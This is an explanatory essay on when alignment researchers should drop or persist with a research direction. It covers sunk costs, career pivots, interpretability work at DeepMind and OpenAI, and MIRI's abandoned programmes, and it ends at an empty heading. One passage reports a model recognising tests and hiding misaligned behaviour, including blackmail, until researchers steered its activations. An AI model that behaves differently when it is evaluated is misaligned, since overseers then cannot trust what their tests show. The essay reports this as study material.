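# When to Drop an Alignment Research Direction and When to Persist

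## What is being decided, and what past effort should count for

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their makers or users intend. One goal in the essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* is to avoid an AI takeover that flagrantly violates the intentions and interests of the systems' designers and users. Researchers run experiments on existing language models, study the internals of neural networks, or do mathematics and philosophy without a particular AI system in mind. Most lines of work stall at some point, and researchers then have to decide whether to continue. Some advise testing ideas quickly and dropping those that show no early promise. Others reply that the hardest parts of alignment need years of work with few visible results, and that dropping ideas quickly steers the field towards easy problems.

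Scientists in every field have to decide when to drop a research direction and when to persist. Alignment researchers also face a deadline whose date nobody knows, and they have very weak evidence about whether their work is relevant to the systems that matter.

An alignment method is of little use if it arrives after the AI systems it was meant for. Researchers' timelines, their estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work, differ widely. A programme that needs ten years looks hopeless to someone who expects such AI in three and sensible to someone who expects it in thirty. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, an essay on choosing a direction in alignment, argues that nearly every starting point would lead to a solution given unlimited time, so a bad choice mainly causes delay. One commenter on the essay narrowed the goal to having a solution in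 time for the first kind of human-level AI that anyone builds, and said that a solution for any other kind would have no effect. Another disagreed, arguing that developers might switch to a different design if it were demonstrably safe.

The weakness of the evidence is probably the worse problem. Alignment researchers care most about systems that do not exist yet, so they study stand-ins and have to guess how well the findings will carry over. The same essay describes two ways this can fail. Someone who catalogues the quirks of a single language model may learn facts that hold only for that model, while someone who builds a general theory of algorithms may never produce anything an engineer could use. Which description fits a given piece of work depends on what one believes about future AI, so two competent people can disagree about whether the same result is progress at all.

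They disagree most about agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and reasoning are. It aims to support alignment whatever form AI takes. A typical question is what it would mean for a machine to keep the same goal after rewriting its own program. Supporters argue that nobody can reliably align something they cannot define. *AI Risk Intro 2* presents the argument that people are so confused about intelligence, values and optimisers that any work they do now is "plausibly not helpful and definitely not reliable". Critics argue that real AI systems may resemble the theory's idealised agents so loosely that theorems about those agents give no useful information, in which case the time would have been better spent on language models.

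### Projects, approaches and agendas

People who call a research direction a failure may mean a project, an approach or an agenda. A project is a single piece of work, an approach is a general method that can include many projects, and an agenda is a long programme built on a view of the whole problem. A researcher can stop at any of these levels, but needs far more evidence to justify giving up an agenda than a project.

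Suppose a team wants to catch a language model lying. It trains a small detector on the model's internal signals, using a few thousand true and false sentences. The detector does well on those sentences but fails on new ones. The team finds that the false sentences in the training set happened to be longer, and the detector had learned to detect length. That project is over, but its failure isn't evidence against the approach of detecting lies from internal signals, because the fault lay in the choice of sentences. If the team had instead found that the signals look the same whether or not the model is lying, it would have reason to doubt the approach, though the broader agenda of making AI safe by understanding its internals could still be worth pursuing.

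In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that a failed experiment may cover perhaps 0.1% of the possible ways to carry out an approach, too few to conclude that the approach does not work, though researchers are tempted to. He recommends asking why each attempt failed, because a good explanation can rule out a whole family of attempts rather than only the one that failed. A feeling that the approach will not work, or a loss of motivation after a few disappointments, is only slight evidence against it.

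*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) recounts how researchers discussed deep neural networks for decades while much of the field regarded them as computationally impractical and lacking in theoretical elegance. Faster hardware removed the practical objection, and in 2012 AlexNet cut the error rate on an image-recognition test so sharply that the field reorganised around the approach. A network that disappointed in 1995 because it lacked computing power was therefore poor evidence about whether the approach could work. The example is easy to overuse, though, because few people write histories of approaches that researchers pursued for decades without success.

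Dropping an entire research agenda is rarer and more drastic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit long associated with agent foundations, did something close to this when it moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication.

### Two ways to be wrong

A researcher can drop a direction that would have worked, or persist with one that will not. Both mistakes are hard to recognize, even years later.

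Someone who leaves a research direction too early never sees the results they would have got by staying. Unless other people continue the work, there is no evidence that leaving was a mistake, while results from the new direction make the move look wise. Neural networks are the exception people remember, because a few researchers kept working on them.

Someone who stays too long sees plenty of results, all compatible with success next year. A hard problem and an impossible one look much alike to the person working on them, since both yield partial results and reasons why the last attempt nearly worked. Researchers can easily mistake output near a problem for traction, the ability to make real progress on it. Steinhardt describes spending months on different attacks on one problem before seeing that they all failed for the same reason, although the data needed to see it had been there after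 a couple of weeks. That was a technical problem on which failure was at least recognisable. A shared flaw could escape notice for much longer in an agenda whose attempts fail less clearly.

Time-boxes and proxy tasks are meant to help researchers notice sooner when they have stayed with a direction too long. A time-box is a fixed period for exploring an idea, with a decision at the end. A proxy task is a test that researchers can run today, whose results should track progress towards a goal they cannot yet measure. Both carry some risk of leading researchers to drop a direction too early.

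### Eighteen months already spent

Suppose a researcher has spent 18 months on method A. She estimates that finishing it would take another 12 months, with a 20% chance of success. Method B, which she has not started, would also take 12 months, with a 35% chance of success. The two methods would be equally valuable if they worked.

B is the better choice. The 18 months should not count for either option, because finishing A would not get them back. If she stays with A to avoid "wasting" them, she commits the sunk-cost fallacy, which is letting time, money or reputation that no later choice can recover decide what to do next. Staying would lower her chance of success by 15 percentage points.

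Past spending pulls people strongly toward continuing a project. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an aircraft company that was developing a plane invisible to radar, just as a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. When the 10-million-dollar project was 90% complete and most of the money was spent, 41 of 48 students voted to spend the last tenth. When nothing had been spent on the plane, only 10 of 60 voted to put a final million dollars into it. Students in the first situation put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, against 34% in the second. These were questionnaires about imaginary money, and seven points is a modest gap. But it still presents a problem, because a researcher who resolves to look only at future costs and chances has to estimate those chances, and past spending may already have inflated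 the estimate.

Past effort can also legitimately change the forecast through the evidence it produced. Suppose our researcher initially gave A a 50% chance of being workable, and thought a workable method had a 40% chance of giving a clear result in any six-month stretch. The probability of three stretches in a row without a clear result is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% if A is workable, and 100% if it is not. After three such stretches, her estimate that A is workable should fall from 50% to 0.216 / (0.216 + 1), or about 18%.

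If workable methods of this kind instead give a result in only 10% of six-month stretches, a workable method has a 72.9% chance of giving none in three stretches, and her estimate falls only to 42%. The same 18 months without a result is therefore strong evidence against the method if the problem is quick, but fairly mild evidence if it is slow. The higher estimate in the slow case does not by itself favour staying, because her chance of a result in the next six months is about 4%, compared with about 7% in the quick case. With a deadline ahead, that difference may matter more than whether the method would work eventually.

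*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay sceptical of how often the label applies, quotes a general rule from McAfee and colleagues (2007) that the size of past investment is irrelevant to a rational decision only when the chance of finishing in the next period, given no success so far, stays constant. In the example above, that chance falls with every empty stretch, which is a reason to leave. In a job of known length, such as checking a long proof line by line, it rises, so the work already done is a good reason to finish. McAfee and colleagues also observe that as the time left shrinks, people have less time to make up for the effort of trying something new, and so may rationally become less willing to switch. In alignment, this weighs against the usual advice to stay nimble because time is short.

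Past effort can also leave behind useful skills and tools. If the 18 months gave our researcher code and know-how that let her finish A in four months instead of twelve, then A offers 5 percentage points of success per month of work against roughly 3 for B, and she should finish A first. The reason is that A now needs less work, not that she has already spent time on it. A researcher can also make the opposite mistake of switching too readily. The same essay describes a program that always picks the most promising option but is over-optimistic about new projects, so it never finishes anything even though it never commits the sunk-cost fallacy.

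### What changing field costs

Skills that do not transfer are a large part of what researchers lose when they leave a direction, and people who study science have tried to measure this loss. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues studied how researchers' work fares when they move away from what they did before. For each paper, they compared the journals in its reference list with those the same author had cited in the previous three years. The resulting score runs from 0, for the same mix of journals, to 1, for no overlap. Their data covered 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020, by researchers with at least five works.

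Papers did worse the further their authors moved from their earlier work. The closest papers drew about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and the most distant drew about 55% fewer. The team also followed 1.07 million preprints (papers posted before a journal accepts them). Virtually all of those with the smallest moves were published within five years, compared with only two-thirds of those with the largest. Patents showed a similar penalty.

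None of this proves that moving causes the decline. A researcher whose old line has dried up, or whose funding has ended, may both move and do worse for that reason. Comparing each person's papers with their other papers controls for lasting differences in talent, but not for temporary problems like these. Hill and colleagues therefore studied moves prompted by retractions. They identified scientists who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers without having written it, and matched them with scientists who had cited different papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected scientists moved further from their earlier work than the comparison group did, and their papers had less impact. This is much better evidence, but a retraction also lowers the value of what those scientists knew, so they might have done worse even if they had stayed.

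*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an independent review of an earlier version for The Unjournal, raised other explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. It also questioned measuring distance by journal rather than by field. Hill and colleagues partly answer these objections by showing that the penalty persists when they sort references into 154 fields instead of some 40,000 journals, and that it looks similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years.

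The study's larger limitation for a stalled researcher is that it compares big moves with small ones, while she needs to compare leaving a failing direction with staying in it. Switching approaches within a subfield wouldn't change a researcher's reference list much, so it would count as a small move. Moving from agent foundations to experiments on language models would probably count as a large one.

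Switching fields seems to set people back even early in their careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one American university. Among students who enrolled, those who had switched disciplines completed the degree at a rate that was, on average, 10.7% lower at any given time than those who had stayed in their field. Switchers published and collected citations at about the same rate as the rest. They were also no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort by citations, which gives little support to the idea that switching is risky but occasionally leads to exceptional success. The study adjusts for grades and test scores, but not for whatever else led people to switch.

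Researchers who leave a topic still keep what they learned in it, however. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, separates specialisation (the share of past work on a topic) from experience (the amount of it). A professor with 25 papers on heart transplants and 25 on other things is less specialised than a postdoc whose only five papers are all on heart transplants, but far more experienced. Across nearly a million biomedical publications, both were associated with high citation counts, experience much more strongly. Two earlier studies that Alnor reviews, one of computer scientists and one of biomedical researchers, suggest that it can work to focus heavily on one subject for a few years and then change.

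Much also depends on how success is measured. The bibliography *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) lists Yang's study of 1.4 million scientists, in which a large increase in topic switching (one standard deviation) made papers 39% more likely to be disruptive. Roughly, a paper is disruptive if later authors cite it in place of the work it built on. Citation counts alone would not measure that benefit.

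The penalty for changing subjects can reverse when the field changes. Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 scientists who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before deep learning took over. Up to 2012, how closely a scientist's new papers resembled their old ones had no clear relation to their citation rank. From 2013 on, ten extra points of resemblance on a 100-point scale was associated with a rank nearly two percentile points lower, but also with roughly 0.3 more papers a year. The effect is small, and it is again a correlation. But anyone judging by output would have thought the scientists who kept to their old subjects were doing well.

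## How to test a direction quickly and when to stop

Much of the advice on when to stop is about arranging the work so that failures show up early, and *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* gives a method for this. Steinhardt writes that he made little progress for over a year before adopting the method and afterwards finished a project every four months on average, though other changes also helped.

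### Doing the most informative task first

Many projects have several parts that must all succeed. Steinhardt's rule is to do first whatever reduces uncertainty most for the time it takes. A researcher who begins with the easy parts has to throw that work away if the hard part turns out to be impossible. Beginning with the hardest part isn't always right either, because it may take days, while a quick check of something else could have shown within an hour that the project won't work.

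In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard task takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. Suppose the researcher learns whether a task has failed only at the end of it. If she starts with the easy task, there is a 10% chance that it fails and she can skip the hard one, which saves 24 minutes on average. If she starts with the hard task, there is a 60% chance that it fails and she can skip the easy one, which saves 18 minutes on average. The easy task should go first, but the difference is small. If its chance of success were 95%, doing it first would save only 12 minutes on average, and the hard task should go first.

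Now suppose that failure has the same chance of coming to light in every minute. If failures arrive at a rate λ, the chance of getting through T minutes without one is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to the task's chance of success, p, gives λ = −ln(p)/T. The rate is about 0.0035 a minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one. The task with the higher rate should go first, which is now the hard task by a small margin.

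The order changes because a hard task that fails takes less time under the second assumption. It always takes the full 240 minutes if failure is visible only at the end, but about 102 minutes on average if failure is visible at any moment, so trying it first wastes much less time. Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are somewhat wrong in practice, and the order matters little here anyway. Under the first assumption, the better order takes 246 minutes on average and the worse one 252. Under the second, both take about 170, so finding out sooner saves far more time than choosing the right order.

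Steinhardt therefore recommends "de-risking", which means testing each part quickly before doing any of them properly. Someone who needs a large dataset can first download a few thousand examples and read some by hand. Someone whose system depends on a difficult component can first use a stand-in that, for instance, looks up the right answers. If the system still performs badly, there is little point in building the real component. A mathematician can look for a counterexample or run a simulation before attempting a proof.

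Quick tests also matter because nobody can try every version of an idea. An approach with three interdependent steps and ten ways to do each has 1,000 combinations. For this reason, Steinhardt emphasizes finding out why an attempt failed, and he rules out a whole approach only when he has a solid argument against it. When he feels discouraged, he looks for such an argument, and if he can't find one, he often ends up more optimistic than before. Ruling out bad ideas quickly also lets him try ideas that have only a small chance of working.

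All this assumes that researchers can recognise failure. That assumption is reasonable for a proof or an accuracy target, but in experiments on language models it is much harder to show that an approach cannot work, and researchers learn little from one failed attempt about the next.

Beginners also can't yet tell which questions matter. The "lean startup" advice to new researchers starts from this premise and recommends treating ideas as a young company treats its products. The researcher writes down ten ideas, asks someone experienced to rank them, shows people rough versions early, and changes course when nobody is interested. The advice is only as good as the judgement of the people consulted. Senior alignment researchers disagree about what progress looks like, so a beginner may just learn one group's taste.

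### Two weeks to signs of life

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) offers a much more specific stopping rule. It comes from a team that works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal workings. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but it was disappointed by the progress and turned to smaller problems on which it could measure success.

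The team sets a time limit for exploratory work and follows its curiosity within it. It aims to have good evidence within two weeks of whether a direction is working, and drops the direction if nothing looks promising. Every few days, the researchers stop to ask what the main idea is and whether they have found anything. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task, preferably after talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one and still want to continue, they may set only one more time limit.

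A proxy task can be as simple as a prediction that a certain change to the model will have a certain effect. The team judges a task by whether success would persuade the researchers that they had moved closer to the larger goal, and whether the result would mean something outside interpretability. Showing that an internal signal seems to represent awareness of being tested is weaker evidence than showing that the model resorts to blackmail more often when steered with a signal taken from test-related prompts.

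The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation, and subtracted the difference from its activity during the tests. Misaligned behaviour then reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The larger goal was to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task was to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from doing so.

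The two-week limit applies to an approach, not to the problem. In one project the team supervised, researchers tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue present in every training example. They kept that goal while going through several datasets and several failed methods. The team accepts that some work, such as designing new network architectures, needs longer, and says readers may treat the rule as a check-in after two weeks. As a check-in, the rule is fairly mild, since anyone with fresh ideas may go on, and it mainly stops people from continuing without having decided to.

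The team acknowledges that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a test made of such cases and miss any careful deception. A harder problem, raised by one commenter, is that the method that works best on today's models could be the wrong one to develop. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret from a current model by writing the first words of its answer for it, but a more capable model might notice the trick and resist. The commenter suggested testing on models trained to expect the trick. Another commenter would let researchers continue without a proxy task if they could explain why one is hard to find and why the work is still worth doing. The reply was that this was reasonable but a high bar.

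### How DeepMind's team lost faith in sparse autoencoders

The team arrived at these rules partly through its work on sparse autoencoders. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild each list accurately from only a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry, called a latent, would stand for one concept, so they could see what the model was representing.

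The team spent much of 2024 on the method. They measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the activations with a given number of latents, and found designs that did better. But the error never came close to zero, and it was unclear what a smaller error would make possible. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he did not think he had learned that much in the first half of 2024.

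The team then tried to use autoencoders to detect whether a user was asking a model for help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the attempt in March 2025. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected a classifier that used only a few latents to ignore accidental features of the training prompts and so work better on unfamiliar ones. They compared it with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations and is about the simplest classifier available.

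The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier using one latent could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 latents, it fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

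The autoencoders also seemed to lose relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The extra training on chat data reduced the drop on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. One latent that separated harmful from harmless prompts very well turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probe and so made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

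Others were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but that simple methods could do about as well. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reported that newer designs rebuilt activations more accurately without doing better on the tasks people cared about. Reconstruction accuracy, which had guided much of the DeepMind team's work in 2024, was therefore a poor proxy for performance on those tasks.

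The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not abandon them. It still valued them for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as latents that track whether a model knows anything about a person or place. Few researchers who stop work on a direction say in advance what would make them start again, but it is a good habit. Smith and colleagues said they would return to sparse autoencoders if they saw an important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on the method's main flaws.

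Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the main experiment was a fair test. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that work better on unfamiliar prompts. The experiment tested whether classifiers improve when they rely on a few sensible concepts, so a failure counts against interpretability in general as much as against autoencoders. The reply was that the decision had never been based on this experiment alone. Several other attempts to use autoencoders had failed, the method had many known defects, and the few successes were contrived or limited to discovery.

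Marks has a point about the single experiment, and Smith and colleagues had also come to doubt that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on it. A failed test counts against a method only to the extent that there was good reason to expect success. Repeated failures are harder to explain away, because a major advance should have produced at least a few clear wins.

Results from 2026 mostly support the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which important parts were fixed at random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 against the trained ones' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for classification, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Such similar scores weaken the case for autoencoders, and also for the tests, which should separate trained autoencoders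 from partly random ones more clearly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's ordinary neurons describe its computations as sparsely as autoencoders do. If that holds generally, there is less reason to build autoencoders.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older ambition of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in the same month as DeepMind's announcement. He argues that researchers who know why an alignment method works are more likely to see when it is about to stop working. Future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so he wants knowledge that carries over. He compares full understanding to a debugger, which shows a programmer at once that several assumptions were wrong, whereas printing values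 one at a time gives only scattered hints.

Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback and thinks this work has it. Researchers can replace part of a network with their explanation of that part and see whether the network still performs. They can also remove everything outside a circuit, the set of components they believe produces a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour survives. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so there is plenty of room to improve.

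As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's circuits with one from 2022, when researchers traced how a language model identifies which person in a sentence is the indirect object. That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads (the components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, and left out other parts of the network. Gao says his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

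The newer circuits come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code and forced most of the connections to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of equal ability. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a piece of text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another registers which kind of mark opened it, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

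In another case, understanding the circuit led to a correct prediction. The model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the preceding text, so the team expected long lists to confuse it, and they did. Long lists also confused ordinary models of similar ability. Ambitious work has therefore passed the kind of check that DeepMind's team asks for.

The comparison with 2022 is imperfect because the earlier researchers explained an existing model, while Gao's team trained new ones to be easy to explain. Gao acknowledges this and expects the methods to extend to existing models. The sparse models are also very inefficient, and the team has not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections while keeping them interpretable.

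The first commenter on Gao's essay questioned the goal itself, because no person can hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind. To answer even one question about the system with certainty, researchers would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in it changes the answer. If they settle for good but incomplete arguments, the commenter saw little difference between the ambitious programme and the pragmatic one. Incomplete arguments are also hard to trust, because networks often compensate when someone disables a part. The commenter mainly disputed what researchers should promise, and still wanted most of this work to continue, partly because much of it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

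Later tests of the sparse models gave mixed results. Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) mostly reproduced the finding that these models have smaller circuits. But Drori also used the extraction procedure to look for a circuit that performed a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time, while a real task of similar form needed about 10 nodes. A procedure that can find a circuit for a nonsense task may also find circuits that the model does not use.

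Drori then studied sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun should match the first name. The two names in his examples always differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the extracted circuits did this, and failed when both names had the same gender. The original model got 81% of those cases right, so it must have worked differently. Drori warns against simply pursuing smaller circuits with better scores. His criticism applies to the extraction procedure, not to sparse training. He also removed components differently from Gao's team, which may have made the problem worse.

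In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off one connection at a time instead of extracting circuits. They recorded where the model's predictions changed and had a language model write a short description of those places. A connection counted as interpretable only if its description reliably matched where predictions changed in new text. About 15% of the nonzero connections passed in Gao's sparse model, against 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. For a sparse and an ordinary model with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%.

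That is progress by Gao's standards, but most connections are still unexplained, and the result describes when a connection matters without explaining what it does. DeepMind's team would also ask what anyone can do with the result, which so far is not much.

### Exploring for longer than two weeks

The Google DeepMind team says that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic does well without following DeepMind's advice. Lindsey's team tends to start from an interesting question and try things until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

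One of the group's projects began by asking what "the Assistant" is, the helpful character a chatbot normally plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They then noticed that a model's characters differ internally mainly in how closely they resemble the Assistant, and they called this direction the "assistant vector". This gave them their first testable question, whether holding a model near the Assistant end would make it safer without making it less capable. DeepMind's team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start.

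For the published version, *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three language models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and found a similar main direction in the internal activity of all three. Models drifted away from the Assistant character in emotionally charged conversations and when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings. Keeping activity along this direction within its normal range reduced harmful and bizarre responses without making the models less capable.

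DeepMind's team accepts the exception partly because Lindsey's group is often among the first to look inside new frontier models and has data that outsiders lack, so even unplanned exploration is likely to turn up something. The team also thinks the group is unusually good at judging which leads are worth following. It does not expect many of its readers to be in that position.

The first reason doesn't fit this project well, since the published experiments used Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that anyone can download. The remaining reasons are taste, which is hard to judge in advance, and luck. A success picked out afterwards is also weak evidence of how often a month or two of open exploration ends with nothing. Still, a limit of two weeks plus one two-week extension would have run out after about four weeks, near the low end of the shorter estimate of how long this project's open exploration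 lasted.

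## What MIRI gave up, and what its retrospectives show

MIRI has given up two research programmes, and people often confuse them. Agent foundations, the theoretical work for which MIRI is best known, had a public agenda from 2014 and led to many published papers. In 2017 MIRI also began new research directions that involved much more engineering, and it kept most of the results private. It gave up the 2017 work in 2020 but employed an agent foundations team until mid-2024. After the 2020 announcement, someone started an online discussion on the premise that MIRI was giving up its approach to agent foundations, and a MIRI employee explained that it was scaling back only the newer directions.

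### The 2017 programme

Both programmes aimed at "deconfusion", which Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, describes in *2018 Update* as becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gives the example of infinity. Even the best mathematicians had muddled ideas about it in 1700, while students today can learn the clearer concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He counts logical induction, a result from agent foundations, as progress of this kind. It is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares valued it because nobody could have written down any such theory a few years earlier, though he did not expect engineers to use it.

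In the 2017 directions, MIRI tried to resolve the same confusions by writing software. MIRI (2017) said it would pursue them while continuing with agent foundations. The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that trains today's neural networks. MIRI wanted the alternative to be transparent and easy to align from the start. Its researchers wrote programs, many in the language Haskell, to test their intuitions. They did not try to match ordinary machine learning in speed or efficiency.

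Soares had some reason to expect the new research to progress faster than agent foundations. He thought good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to it, whereas the older work needed an unusual kind of mathematician, and he found it easier to see what to try next. But he acknowledged that outsiders would have to accept its value mostly on the basis of abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations.

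MIRI also decided to keep its research secret by default. It worried that its ideas might help others build more powerful AI, and its researchers reported that they thought more freely when their ideas would stay private. Soares listed drawbacks, including harder recruiting, less feedback from other scientists, and donors being unable to tell whether the work deserved support. He still expected secrecy to speed up the research considerably.

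### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to die soon. A year later, in *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser* (2019), he reported "steady progress", though slower than he had expected. He felt a little less confused every week. Typically, he and his colleagues would get stuck on a problem for hours, then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly. Sometimes they found that one mathematical tool fitted several seemingly unrelated problems. He was disappointed that this groundwork had taken so much of the time, and expected more exciting results "reasonably soon". MIRI was about to reach 20 people on its research team and planned to add around ten more by the end of 2021.

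Those results did not come. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2020), published that December, reported Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution by MIRI, the inherent difficulty of the domain, or a flaw in the underlying theory.

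Whether anyone should try the approach again depends on why it failed. If MIRI carried out the work badly, another team could reasonably try the same approach. If the domain was too difficult, the approach might still succeed with much more time. If the theory was flawed, nobody should repeat it. MIRI stopped without knowing the cause, so its failure is weaker evidence against the approach than the word "failed" suggests.

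Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and thought someone might rescue the projects by finding out what had gone wrong. But a rescue would take time away from the search for better plans. Some of the staff tried to rescue the 2017 work, some moved to different experiments, and others left because MIRI was turning away from the research that suited them.

The leaders had no replacement ready. They were as pessimistic as before about most of the alternatives they had seen, and MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described them as looking for "new angles of attack". Unlike the researcher in the earlier example, who had a method B to move to after 18 months on method A, MIRI was giving up a disappointing approach to look for a new one.

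Based on what MIRI published, the decision to stop seems reasonable. Soares had written that he expected good results soon, and he changed his mind when another year passed without them. But his weekly sense of growing clarity was a poor guide. In 2019 he took it as a sign that the work was on a productive track, and within about a year he had given up on the work.

### Too slow for the deadline

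Soares lost hope partly because the work was moving slowly. He argued that the alignment field has a deadline, so researchers should give up work that is too slow to meet it and turn to projects with a real chance of shaping the first human-level AI systems. By this criterion, they may have to drop an approach even if its theory is sound.

To illustrate the criterion with invented numbers, suppose bet A needs 15 years and has a 40% chance of working, while bet B needs 3 years and has a 10% chance. The two bets are equally valuable if they work, and worth nothing if the deadline arrives first. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it doesn't arrive within 15 years is 0.9^15, or about 20.6%. Bet A's chance of succeeding in time is 40% of that, or about 8.2%.

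| Chance each year that the deadline arrives | Bet A succeeds in time | Bet B succeeds in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 5.1% |

The bets are equally good when the yearly chance is about 11%. Below that A is better, and above it B is.

Slow progress counts against A even when it gives no reason to doubt the theory. Suppose that after a few disappointing years the researchers still give A a 40% chance of working eventually, but now think it needs another 25 years. At 10% a year, its chance of succeeding in time falls from 8.2% to 2.9%, and B becomes a much better bet. Soares described roughly this position.

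MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, and their median forecast was that AI of this kind was nine years away. If that means an even chance of such AI arriving within nine years, with the same chance each year, the yearly chance is about 7.4%. At that rate, bet A scores 12.6% and bet B 7.9%. Anyone who accepted that forecast and still preferred short bets would have to think that MIRI's research was slower than A, or less likely to work. Soares and Yudkowsky may also have expected such AI sooner than their median colleague did.

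The example leaves out what happens after B fails. A team could use the same 15 years to make up to five bets like B, one after another, stopping if one worked. If each bet had a 10% chance of working regardless of how the others turned out, and the deadline had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the team would have about an 18.6% chance of succeeding in time, more than twice the chance with A. But this requires several good short bets that don't all fail for the same reason, and MIRI's leaders didn't think they had them. They considered most of the field's popular proposals unlikely to solve the real problem, and a quick project that solves an easier problem doesn't count as a bet like B.

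The example also leaves out the value of unfinished work, although a partial theory may help other researchers, or AI systems that take it over. It also assumes that no one can change the deadline. If governments slowed AI development enough to cut the yearly chance from 20% to 10%, A's chance of succeeding in time would rise from 1.4% to 8.2%, while B's would rise only from 5.1% to 7.3%. So anyone who expects to win a long delay has more reason to continue slow theoretical work. MIRI soon began to campaign for such a delay, and then parted with its theorists.

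### From research to policy

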